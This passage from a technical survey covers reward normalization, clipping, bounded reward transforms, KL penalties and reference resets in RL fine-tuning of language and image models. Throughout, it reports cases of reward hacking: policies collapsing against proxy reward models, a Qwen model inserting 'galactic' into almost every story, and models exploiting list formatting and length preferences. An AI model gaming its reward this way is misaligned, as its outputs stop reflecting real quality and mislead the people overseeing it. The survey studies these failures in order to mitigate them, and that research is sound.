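| No division, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |

Removing the division improved every held-out score and barely lowered the text score. But it recovered only about half of the loss in the aesthetic score and an eighth of the loss in HPSv3, and all the held-out scores stayed below their starting values. Adding a small KL penalty recovered nearly all of the losses but lowered the text score. The pattern was the same on a second task, which used a rule-based reward for drawing the right objects in the right places, though removing the division helped less.

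The two unpenalized runs reached nearly the same text score, so the run without the division probably hadn't just made less progress. He et al. don't report the KL of either run, so it is unclear whether removing the division reduced drift or made the same drift less harmful. The experiment also doesn't directly test their explanation, which is that learned reward models give near-identical scores. Both training rewards were rule-based, and the learned models were used only to measure the damage.

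The full GARDO method applies its KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose training score is suspiciously high compared with their scores from two other reward models, and it periodically resets the reference model. With β = 0.04, it reached a text score of 0.92, an HPSv3 score of 9.75 and a diversity of 21.60 after 600 steps.

For language models trained on learned rewards, no test isolates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation as cleanly. The closest is Hu and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, in which GRPO drifted further than REINFORCE++ for the same benchmark score, but those two methods differ in several other ways.

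### A group mean with a batch deviation

The hybrid described earlier, a group mean with a batch σ, avoids magnifying near-identical scores. It also gives a KL term in the loss the same effective coefficient on every prompt. Liu and colleagues recommend this combination for reasoning models. Their experiments, all on mathematics problems with known answers, compared the methods at different reward scales:

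| Mean | Divisor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Group σ | Worked reliably at every reward scale |
| Batch | Batch σ | Improved more steadily when the reward scale was large |
| Group | Batch σ | More robust than either |

The effect of reward scale is hard to explain from the formulas. Multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies σ by the same constant, so the advantages stay the same under all three methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scale changes the strength of the normalization through σ, but exact whitening would cancel that change. Ordinary variation between runs could produce a difference, and so could the small constant that most code adds to σ if the rewards were tiny. Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that division destabilizes training on easy problems is better supported.

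They prefer the batch σ, but Ge and colleagues found the group σ better on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same baseline and group size. Both used right-or-wrong mathematics rewards. With such rewards, the choice of σ can change the relative weight of two mixed groups of eight by only a factor of 1.5. Differences in the models and the difficulty of the problems could easily outweigh an effect that small.

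## Clipping rewards and keeping them bounded

Whitening puts rewards on a common scale but doesn't limit any single score, so an answer that scored far above the rest still does. Many engineers therefore clip the rewards or pass them through a bounded function. Two other steps in the same training code are also called "clipping", but neither limits how much reward the policy can gain by drifting.

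### Three kinds of clipping

*Reward clipping* changes what the policy maximizes by moving any score outside a chosen interval to the nearest end of it before the algorithm computes advantages. For example, *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) starts with rewards of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, adjusts them to encourage exploration, and then clips the results to between −3 and 3.

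*Ratio clipping* is the band that PPO and GRPO place on ρ, a token's new probability divided by its old one. For an advantage $A$, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives PPO's objective as the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The rewards stay as they were.

*Gradient-norm clipping*, the cap on gradient length described earlier, limits how much one unusual batch can change the weights, but the weights can still drift if many ordinary batches push them in the same direction.

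*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that ratio and gradient-norm clipping offer little protection against overoptimization. The paper's plain PPO run clipped ratios at ε = 0.2, capped the gradient norm at 5 and used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005). After one epoch, the policy won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons against the model it started from.

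### Why ratio clipping limits an update but not drift

PPO's clip removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio further outside the clip range, but the ratio can still move. The token's own gradient is zero once it leaves the range, but other tokens' gradients still change the shared weights and can move its ratio further out. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) measured this on a simulated humanoid robot and found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded $1+\epsilon$, though the average KL between successive policies stayed small. The learning rate may be much of the reason the KL stayed small. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed the ratio clip, and with a small learning rate the average KL stayed small on all eight simulated control tasks.

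*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that keeping the ratio within the clipping range doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. Clipping acts only on sampled tokens. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and the batch contains only the first. If the update changes these probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the sampled token's ratio is 1, but the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one is infinite.

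*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes that if every ratio stayed in bounds, the total variation between the policies (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) would be bounded too. With all ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation is at most 0.1, and the KL of the new policy from the old is at most 0.02 nats per token. Over a 500-token answer, that still allows 10 nats in a single round.

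The changes these limits allow also compound from round to round. A token whose probability rises by 20% per round stays within the band each time, but goes from one in a million to one half in 72 rounds.

Some newer methods replace clipping. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, enforce a KL limit on each token and report faster, more stable training on mathematics and code. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, use a quadratic penalty on the ratio. The penalty matched clipping on reasoning benchmarks and made policies less prone to exploit a preference for long answers.

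### Five transforms of the same rewards

A bounded reward limits what the policy can gain from an extreme answer. Engineers have several ways to impose the bound:

| Transform | New reward |
|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | $\min(r, c)$ |
| Clipping at one standard deviation | $\mathrm{clip}(r,\; \mu - s,\; \mu + s)$ |
| Min-max scaling | $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ |
| Log-sigmoid | $\ln \sigma(r - r_{85})$ |
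| Preference As Reward (PAR) | average of $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ over reference answers |

Here μ, $s$, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are running statistics of the rewards. The value $r_{85}$ estimates the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of one answer from the starting model. The log-sigmoid transform has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit.

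The next table shows the wide reward after each transform. The statistics come from the starting policy, the ceiling is 2, and PAR uses all four answers as references.

| | New rewards of A, B, C, D | Margin of D over C | Variance | Factor on D's odds over C at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 22,000 |
| Hard ceiling | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| One standard deviation | 0.38, 1, 2, 2.62 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 480 |
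| Min-max | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 28 |
| Log-sigmoid | −2.73, −1.83, −1.08, −0.54 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 220 |
| PAR | 0.23, 0.40, 0.60, 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 5.5 |

Min-max scaling divides every margin by 3, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 3. On scores this close together, PAR also mainly changes the scale, giving margins of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.17.

PAR and min-max scaling begin to differ when the policy finds an answer E that scores 10. E's raw margin over D is 7, but PAR reduces it to 0.23, only slightly more than D's margin over C. Min-max scaling doesn't flatten the top of the scale. Since the range is now 10, it gives E a margin of 0.7 over D and shrinks D's margin over C to 0.1.

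### What saturation prevents and what it costs

Suppose again that the proxy overrates D, so that the gold rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 1. As β approaches zero, the raw reward moves the policy entirely to D, and the gold gain falls to zero. With a ceiling of 2, C and D earn the same proxy reward, so the policy splits its answers evenly between them. The gold gain is then 0.5, and the drift halves from 1.39 to 0.69 nats.

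If D really is the best answer, with a gold reward of 3, the same ceiling limits the gold gain to 1.0, whereas optimizing the raw reward would achieve a gain of 1.5. Even at 0.69 nats, optimizing the raw reward would achieve a gain of 1.20.

PAR and the log-sigmoid never create exact ties, so D still scores above C, and a policy with no KL penalty still ends up giving only D if it trains long enough. They therefore limit drift only if training stops early or there is a KL penalty. With a penalty, if all rewards lie within an interval of width $R$, no answer's log-ratio at the tilted optimum can exceed $R/\beta$, so neither can the KL. For PAR, $R = 1$, so the KL can't exceed 10 nats at β = 0.1. At the β = 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the limit is 200 nats, which is too high to matter in practice. Without a penalty, a bounded reward puts no limit on drift. *DAPO* (2025), for example,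 uses rewards of 1 and −1 and drops the KL term because a reasoning model can diverge significantly from its starting point during training.

Saturation also weakens the learning signal. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the reference score, 0.045 at 3 points above it and 0.0025 at 6 points above. Once most answers score that high, their rewards barely differ. Razin and colleagues extended their vanishing-gradient bound to the penalized objective, where it depends on the variance of the penalized reward (the reward minus the KL term). A saturated policy can therefore still get a gradient from the penalty, which pulls it back toward the reference.

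*SHIFT* (2026) reports this problem in training a video model. Its reward came from networks that distinguish real motion from generated motion. Passing their scores through a sigmoid pushed most of them close to 0 or 1, so the advantages had almost no variance and training stalled. The sigmoid wasn't centered on a reference answer, which probably made the saturation worse. Training worked when it used the raw scores and clipped the advantages instead.

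Flattening the top of a reward loses less useful information when the high scores are unreliable. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among high-scoring answers matters most for the outcome of RL. It compared rewards based on written rubrics with a stronger judge. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2% of comparisons in the low-reward region but only 40.3% in the high-reward region, so flattening the top of such a reward would lose little. Refining the rubrics with four excellent pairs of answers raised agreement in the high-reward region to 49.2%. Refinement can therefore improve the high scores, whereas a transform would only reduce their influence.

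### Bounded rewards can still give large advantages

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can undo the bounding. Suppose three answers in a group score 3 and the fourth scores 10. The advantages are −0.58 for each of the first three and 1.73 for the fourth. If PAR first reduces the gap from 7 to 0.23, the advantages do not change, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the scale. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) applies a sigmoid to its reward model's scores before GRPO. In groups with more than two distinct scores, the sigmoid changes the relative gaps between answers, but it does not make the advantages smaller overall.

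*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a case in which whitening a bounded reward did damage. Language-model agents received an extra, bounded reward for predicting what would happen next. When their main rewards barely differed, whitening turned the small prediction reward into advantages of magnitude 5 to 9. Only the number of values in the pool limited these advantages, since a whitened score among $n$ values can't exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the range of the rewards.

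### The log-sigmoid transform at equal KL

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of success. An answer is good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. The ideal policy keeps the starting model's probabilities but gives more weight to answers that are likely to be good:

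$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{good} \mid y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The tilted optimum has this form if the reward is $\ln P(\text{good} \mid y)$, which is the log-sigmoid of the centered score.

If two answers would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the raw reward at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between the answers, and a reward model probably can't measure it.

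If the reference is too low, the reward saturates while the answers are still poor. If it is too high, the transform only subtracts a constant from every score and has no effect. The reference also has to vary by prompt, because the preference loss doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by testing centering and the log-sigmoid separately. Centering alone changed nothing, and the log-sigmoid without centering made results worse.

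The experiments used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, at several KL coefficients. At every level of KL, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate over the starting model than the original reward did, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. At matched KL, the policy trained on the transformed reward gave fewer answers with very low or very high scores. It also used known shortcuts less, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

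The comparison is at equal KL, so the policy can't have won simply by moving less. The evaluation with the larger reward model does favor the transform, though, because a helpful answer counted as a win if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, which is very close to what the transformed reward trains the policy to do. The PaLM 2 comparison used ordinary answers and doesn't have this problem.

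The transform also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance of being good on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw scores add up to the same total for both answers, so they favor neither. If the judgments are independent, the transformed scores add up to the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good on both. At β = 1, the transformed scores favor the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

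### Nine runs with the same peak

Fu and colleagues compared bounded rewards with other remedies, using PPO on two base models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, and two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Their reward models ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. For Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback, they scored each policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the starting model as the opponent. The length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers, were:

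| | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clipping at one standard deviation | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Magnitude penalty in reward-model training | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Separate length score (ODIN) | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Averaged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 69.0% |
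| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

After one epoch, the methods range from total collapse to a clear improvement over the starting model. At their best checkpoints, they are nearly tied. PAR did slightly worse at its "best" checkpoint than at the end because Fu and colleagues picked checkpoints by win rate on their own test set of at most 256 prompts. Differences of a point or two in the last column therefore mean little.

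Bounding the reward widened the window in which an engineer could stop training, but, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, it did not raise peak quality. A wider window helps when checking quality takes a lot of time or money. A developer who can test checkpoints often and keep the best one would have done as well with plain PPO.

The paper states that PAR beats its competitors by at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval, but its results after one epoch show PAR leading min-max scaling by 3.8 points with length control and 4.4 without.

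Longer training separated the leading methods more clearly. Over two epochs, min-max scaling and WARM declined, while PAR held its win rate. Even PAR eventually showed signs of reward hacking with Llama3-8B on HH-RLHF, after its win rate had stayed above 60% between steps 10,000 and 30,000.

### Why some limits failed

Under plain PPO, whitening, clipping and the log-sigmoid, response quality began to fall when the proxy reward passed about 6, a threshold specific to that reward model's scale. PAR and min-max scaling did not reach that score in the first epoch. Fu and colleagues also converted scores into predicted preference over the reference answers. The predictions roughly matched the judge's win rate up to a predicted preference of 0.8, after which the win rate fell sharply.

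A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced hacking, and lower ceilings reduced it more. Clipping at one standard deviation probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises as the policy finds higher scores. The whitened arm has no ceiling. The magnitude penalty adds the squares of the scores, times 0.005, to the reward model's loss, which restrains scores on the training pairs but not on the unfamiliar answers the policy later finds.

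Min-max scaling can't have worked through saturation, because it never flattens the top of the reward curve. It strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. If the raw scores span 20 points, β = 0.005 with min-max scaling has the same effect as β = 0.1 without it. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced reward hacking. New extreme scores widen the range, which strengthens the relative penalty further.

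PAR also strengthens the penalty, but by an amount that depends on the score. Near a given score, the effective coefficient is β divided by the slope of the sigmoid at that score. With β = 0.005 and a single reference, this is 0.02 at the reference score, 0.11 at 3 points above it and 2 at 6 points above. The policy can move fairly freely toward good answers, but drifting toward extreme ones adds little reward. This may be why PAR reached a higher win rate than plain PPO with β = 0.1, although their proxy rewards were similar. The curves for both methods plot win rate and proxy reward against training steps rather than KL, so it is unclear how much of PAR's advantage comes from using drift better and how much from drifting less.

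Fu and colleagues give another reason to bound rewards, which is that large ones destabilize PPO's value model. Their loss curves support this, but their theory is weak. One theorem bounds the variance of returns by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the discount on later rewards, but their runs used γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. Leaving the KL terms aside, the return in these runs is a single number between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1/4. The other theorem, that the sigmoid minimizes gradient variance among functions that increase from 0 to 1, is wrong. The proof minimizes the average of $f(z)^2$ for normally distributed $z$, but the flatter function $\sigma(z/2)$ gives a lower average. Flattening the curve further lowers the average even more, but it also erases the reward signal.

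In the experiments, centered functions did better than uncentered ones, and a single reference answer worked about as well as ten. With a curve that started flat and then rose steeply, the policy learned slowly and later hacked the reward.

### GRPO and larger models

Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they replaced PPO with GRPO, using groups of five. The win rate fell late in training, but the proxy reward fell with it. They attribute this to GRPO's normalization. That can't be the whole explanation, because whitening rewards with a running mean and standard deviation didn't prevent reward hacking in PPO. GRPO whitens rewards separately for each prompt and has no value model, and either difference could matter.

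Removing the value model doesn't prevent reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports hacking with Dr. GRPO, which has no value model. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't prevent it either, since the image models described earlier hacked their rewards under full GRPO.

Ono and colleagues also propose limiting advantages by their reliability. Their method reduces each advantage by an amount proportional to the distance between the reward model's vector for the answer and the group's average vector. An answer that differs greatly from the others but scores only slightly better loses most of its influence, and its advantage can even change sign. A reward clip would leave that answer's score unchanged while lowering a high score that is well supported. In tests with Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies, the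 method reached the highest gold win rate in most settings.

Fu and colleagues tested PAR on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but reward hacking also occurs in larger models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When they trained on the reward model alone, its score kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell. By the end, almost every story the policy wrote contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

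Their remedy leaves the scale alone and changes the ranking. Every five steps, a separate language model looks for suspicious habits among the answers and can add one to a list. A judge model then subtracts 0.5 from an answer's reward for each listed habit it shows. The benchmark scores were:

| | Counseling, peak | Counseling, final | Stories, peak | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
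| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Here both the peak score and the final score rose. An increasing transform such as PAR can't correct the order of two answers that the reward model ranks wrongly, but a penalty on the worse answer can. The method depends on the language models detecting the bad habits. The policy still exploited the most common ones at a low rate until training ended.

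## Setting the KL penalty against the reward scale

Bounding a reward limits what the policy can gain by drifting. Engineers can also control drift directly, most simply by adjusting the KL coefficient β. If β stays fixed, doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so the policy drifts further. Other controls partly or fully cancel the effect of the reward scale.

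### A controller that moves β

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

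β rises when the policy has drifted past the target and falls when it hasn't reached it. A single update changes β by at most 2%. One experiment, with answers of 24 tokens, had a target of 8 nats.

Suppose a policy has settled at its target KL of 0.44 nats under the wide reward with β = 1, and then all the rewards double. The optimum at β = 1 is now 0.93 nats away, so the error hits its upper limit and β starts rising by 2% per update. If the policy always sat at the optimum for the current β, β would pass 1.7 after about 28 updates and come within 1% of 2 after about 45. At β = 2 the optimum is back at 0.44 nats. Because the controller adjusts β by percentages, the recovery time depends only on the factor by which the rewards changed.

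Real policies take time to respond to changes in β, which can cause problems. At the start of a run the KL is zero, so the controller cuts β by 2% per update. After 100 updates β is at 13% of its initial value and has to rise again while the policy is already drifting past the target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive controller in which the reward began to fall midway. The paper attributes the fall to the policy having moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but at a much higher KL.

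The controller also regulates only the average KL. Prompts whose rewards are widely spread still drift further than the rest.

### Budgets, early stopping and constraints

A KL budget is a limit rather than a target: the policy maximizes expected reward subject to KL ≤ K. β then becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which training can adjust by

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \beta + s\,(\mathrm{KL} - K)\big).$$

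β then scales with the rewards, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the step $s$ has units of reward too and should grow with them, or the adjustment will take longer.

Some developers apply a KL limit only after training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive controller, tried initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20. In its developers' experience, higher KL values accompanied repetitive text that exploited the reward.

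Early stopping at a chosen KL needs no coefficient. Under the idealized update, reward scale changes how many steps the policy takes to reach that KL, but not the resulting policy. KL has to be checked fairly often, because if drift grows with the square of the number of steps, stopping 10% late overshoots the chosen KL by 21%. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold reward depended only on the KL reached, so early stopping would have worked as well as a penalty.

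Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits the reward instead. It combines several reward models and learns Lagrange multipliers that keep each score from passing the point where higher values stop tracking quality. The method doesn't correct for reward scale automatically, so if one model's scores double, its threshold must double too, or the constraint will stop the policy too soon.

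None of these methods supplies the right limit, which an engineer still has to find by measuring quality.

### Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

All of this assumes that the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference, but some common code doesn't do that. Let $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled answer. The plain estimator of the KL is $-\ln\rho$, and the popular lower-noise one is $\rho - 1 - \ln\rho$. Take the earlier policy that gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, where the reference gives each 0.5:

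| Estimator | Answer given 90% of the time | Answer given 10% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.368 |
| Lower-noise | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.368 |

When the code subtracts β times the estimate from the reward, the plain estimator penalizes the common answer and gives the rare one a bonus, which moves the policy back toward 50/50. The lower-noise estimator penalizes the rare answer much more heavily than the common one, so the update makes it rarer still and moves the policy away from the reference, even though the logged KL is right on average.

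Placing the estimate in the loss means differentiating it directly, and that changes the picture again. The plain estimator's gradient then averages exactly zero, so it adds noise and no restraint. The lower-noise estimator does restrain the policy, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows that for one-step answers its gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with the two distributions swapped. The whole effect comes from the term $\rho - 1$, whose only job was to reduce noise. The optimal policy under the swapped penalty is

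$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the wide reward, the two penalties give:

| β | Intended penalty: probability of D | Intended penalty: drift (nats) | Swapped penalty: probability of D | Swapped penalty: drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

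Multiplying the rewards and β by the same constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged under either penalty, so multiplying the rewards alone still has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. But with the swapped penalty, the probability of low-scoring answers falls much more slowly as β decreases. For long answers, the usual code applies the swapped penalty token by token, on text that the current policy wrote.

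Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations of estimator and placement by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with RLOO, at values of β from 0.05 to 1. With the lower-noise estimator in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β. With the plain estimator in the loss, some runs were unstable, and the stable ones resembled training with no penalty, as its zero average gradient suggests. Training was stable with the plain estimator in the reward and with the lower-noise estimator in the loss, and the former gave better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on out-of-domain science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In both stable combinations, smaller β gave higher accuracy.

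The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from answers that older versions of it wrote. Shah and colleagues found that both stable combinations kept training steady where runs with no penalty became unstable. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a possible reason. At the penalized optimum, the reward minus $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every answer. Under the wide reward with β = 1, it is 2.05 for A, B, C and D. If the baseline is the group mean of these penalized rewards, every advantage is zero, whichever policy sampled the answers, so stale data doesn't push the policy off its optimum. Without a KL term, the update would have to reweight each answer by its probability ratio, and the variance of those weights typically grows exponentially with answer length. The argument covers only penalties in the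 reward, so it doesn't explain why the swapped penalty in the loss was stable too.

### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference eventually holds the policy in place. Some developers therefore replace it during training with a copy of the current policy. If each round of training reaches its penalized optimum exactly, the rounds simply multiply:

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

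If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, $k$ rounds produce the same policy as a single run with coefficient β/k. With the wide reward and β = 1, the drift from the original model is 0.44 nats after one round, 0.93 after two and 1.39 after ten. β therefore limits only the drift per round, not the total. Doubling the rewards halves the number of rounds needed to reach the same policy. The KL from the newest reference drops to zero at every reset, so a budget for total drift has to use the KL from the original model.

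In practice, resets and a smaller β give different results. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and plotted the gold score against KL from the initial model. For Pythia-1B, no fixed β matched the runs with resets. The win rates over reference summaries were:

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
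| Resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage of resets over the ordinary KL penalty to the flatter regions that long training within each round tends to find, and they say it is important to keep training after the reward has levelled off. Resets also took many more gradient steps. On AlpacaFarm instructions, the advantage mostly disappeared. Resets beat the ordinary KL penalty by half a point with the 0.5B model, but lost by half a point at 1.5B and by 3.6 points at 3B.

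### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a different reason why resets and a weak penalty lead to different results. They measure a policy by its *coverage*, the expected number of samples needed to see one of the top-scoring answers, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. Their main negative result is that coverage can get exponentially worse while the average reward rises at every step.

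The plotted example has one prompt and 102 answers. The best answer scores 1 and starts with a probability of 1/16. A runner-up scores 0.8 and starts at 1/3, and the other 100 answers score 0. Because the ordinary gradient is larger for answers that are already common, the runner-up's logit rises by 0.157 in the first step at a learning rate of 1, while the best answer's rises by only 0.042. The average reward increases from 0.33 to 0.36, but the probability of the best answer falls from 6.25% to 6.16%. As this continues, the best answer becomes so rare that its gradient almost vanishes, and the average reward barely changes for a long time.

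A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this. To let the final policy score above 0.99, the penalty has to be weak, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has nearly disappeared. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.042, close to the largest value that allowed such a score, and the policy took 7,364 steps to reach 0.99. With β = 1.28 and a reset every 100 steps, it took 2,911 steps, and with a reset every 10 steps, it took 520.

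The theorem uses a harsher example, in which the best answer starts at 1/6 and the runner-up scores $1 - 3\varepsilon$. Before the policy can come within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, its coverage must exceed

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\,e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})},$$

with any KL coefficient or none. For ε = 0.001, the best answer's probability falls below 1 in 380. For ε = 0.0001, it falls below one in 10 billion, and training takes more than 50 billion steps even at the highest learning rate that the theorem covers. The runner-up scores 0.9997 in that case, so a stalled policy would give up very little reward. And at ε = 1/64, the largest value allowed, the bound is too weak to rule out anything. The theorem shows that good starting coverage guarantees nothing by itself, not that typical runs collapse this badly.

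Resets help because they permit a strong penalty. Each round asks for only a small improvement, which the gradient can find before coverage deteriorates, and the improvements add up. If the base model's coverage is $C$, then after $T$ rounds the average reward is within

$$\frac{\beta \ln(2C)}{T}$$

of the maximum, and on most prompts every intermediate policy gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model did. With $C = 6$, β = 1 and 100 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.025. The condition is that each round ends very close to its own optimum, within about 0.00000005 nats in this case. No practical run could verify that. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take just one to four gradient steps on each batch.

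They also prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets need a number of steps that grows only polynomially with $C$ and 1/ε. Their version of PPO with clipping sets β equal to the largest possible reward, so β scales with the reward. Clipping helps the proof by limiting how much a few extreme probability ratios can distort a batch. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is still an open question.

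The negative result assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every answer. The complete guarantees for PPO without clipping assume that the policy's logits and the reward are linear in the same fixed features. All the results treat an answer as a single choice instead of a sequence of tokens, and the demonstration uses the 102-answer example, not a language model. "Best" means best according to the training reward, so if that reward overrates some answers, resets will move the policy to them more efficiently.

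### Training without a KL term

Many reasoning recipes avoid choosing β by dropping the penalty. Examples include the GLM-4.5, Olmo and DAPO runs mentioned earlier and, according to Huang and colleagues, Open-Reasoner-Zero. A program that checks final answers doesn't extrapolate badly to unfamiliar text the way a learned reward model does, so the penalty has less to protect against. The penalty can also lower accuracy, as it did in Shah and colleagues' on-policy runs, and it requires running a second model on every answer. The developers of ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training, found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, but they used resets instead of removing it. DeepSeek-R1's developers also used resets, and according to Ackermann and colleagues, Kimi's developers kept a KL penalty for stability.

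Without a KL penalty, the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the policy moves, because Adam mostly cancels a constant reward scale and ratio clipping limits movement only within each round. A right-or-wrong reward also stops moving the policy on a problem once the policy always solves it.

That last limit allows very different amounts of drift for the same reward. On a problem that the reference solves half the time, a policy that learns to succeed every time drifts only 0.69 nats if it keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. If it instead always gives one particular 500-token solution, and the reference gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.8, it drifts 112 nats.

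Some evidence suggests that RL tends toward the lower end of such ranges. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal on "RL's Razor", the principle that RL favors, among the policies that solve a new task, those close in KL to the original model. Across several kinds of RL and supervised training, the KL on the new task's prompts predicted how much of its earlier abilities the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. They put the original model first in the KL, the reverse of the order used for policy drift here, so their values aren't directly comparable with the other figures. The finding is also relative to supervised training, so it doesn't establish that an unpenalized RL run stays close to the original model in absolute terms.

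The clearest measurements of drift without a KL penalty come from Gao and colleagues' PPO runs against learned reward models. There is much less evidence from reasoning runs. A stable accuracy curve does not show that drift is small, since policies 0.69 and 112 nats from the reference can have the same accuracy. Developers who drop the penalty can still measure drift with little compute by periodically scoring a small sample of answers with the original model.
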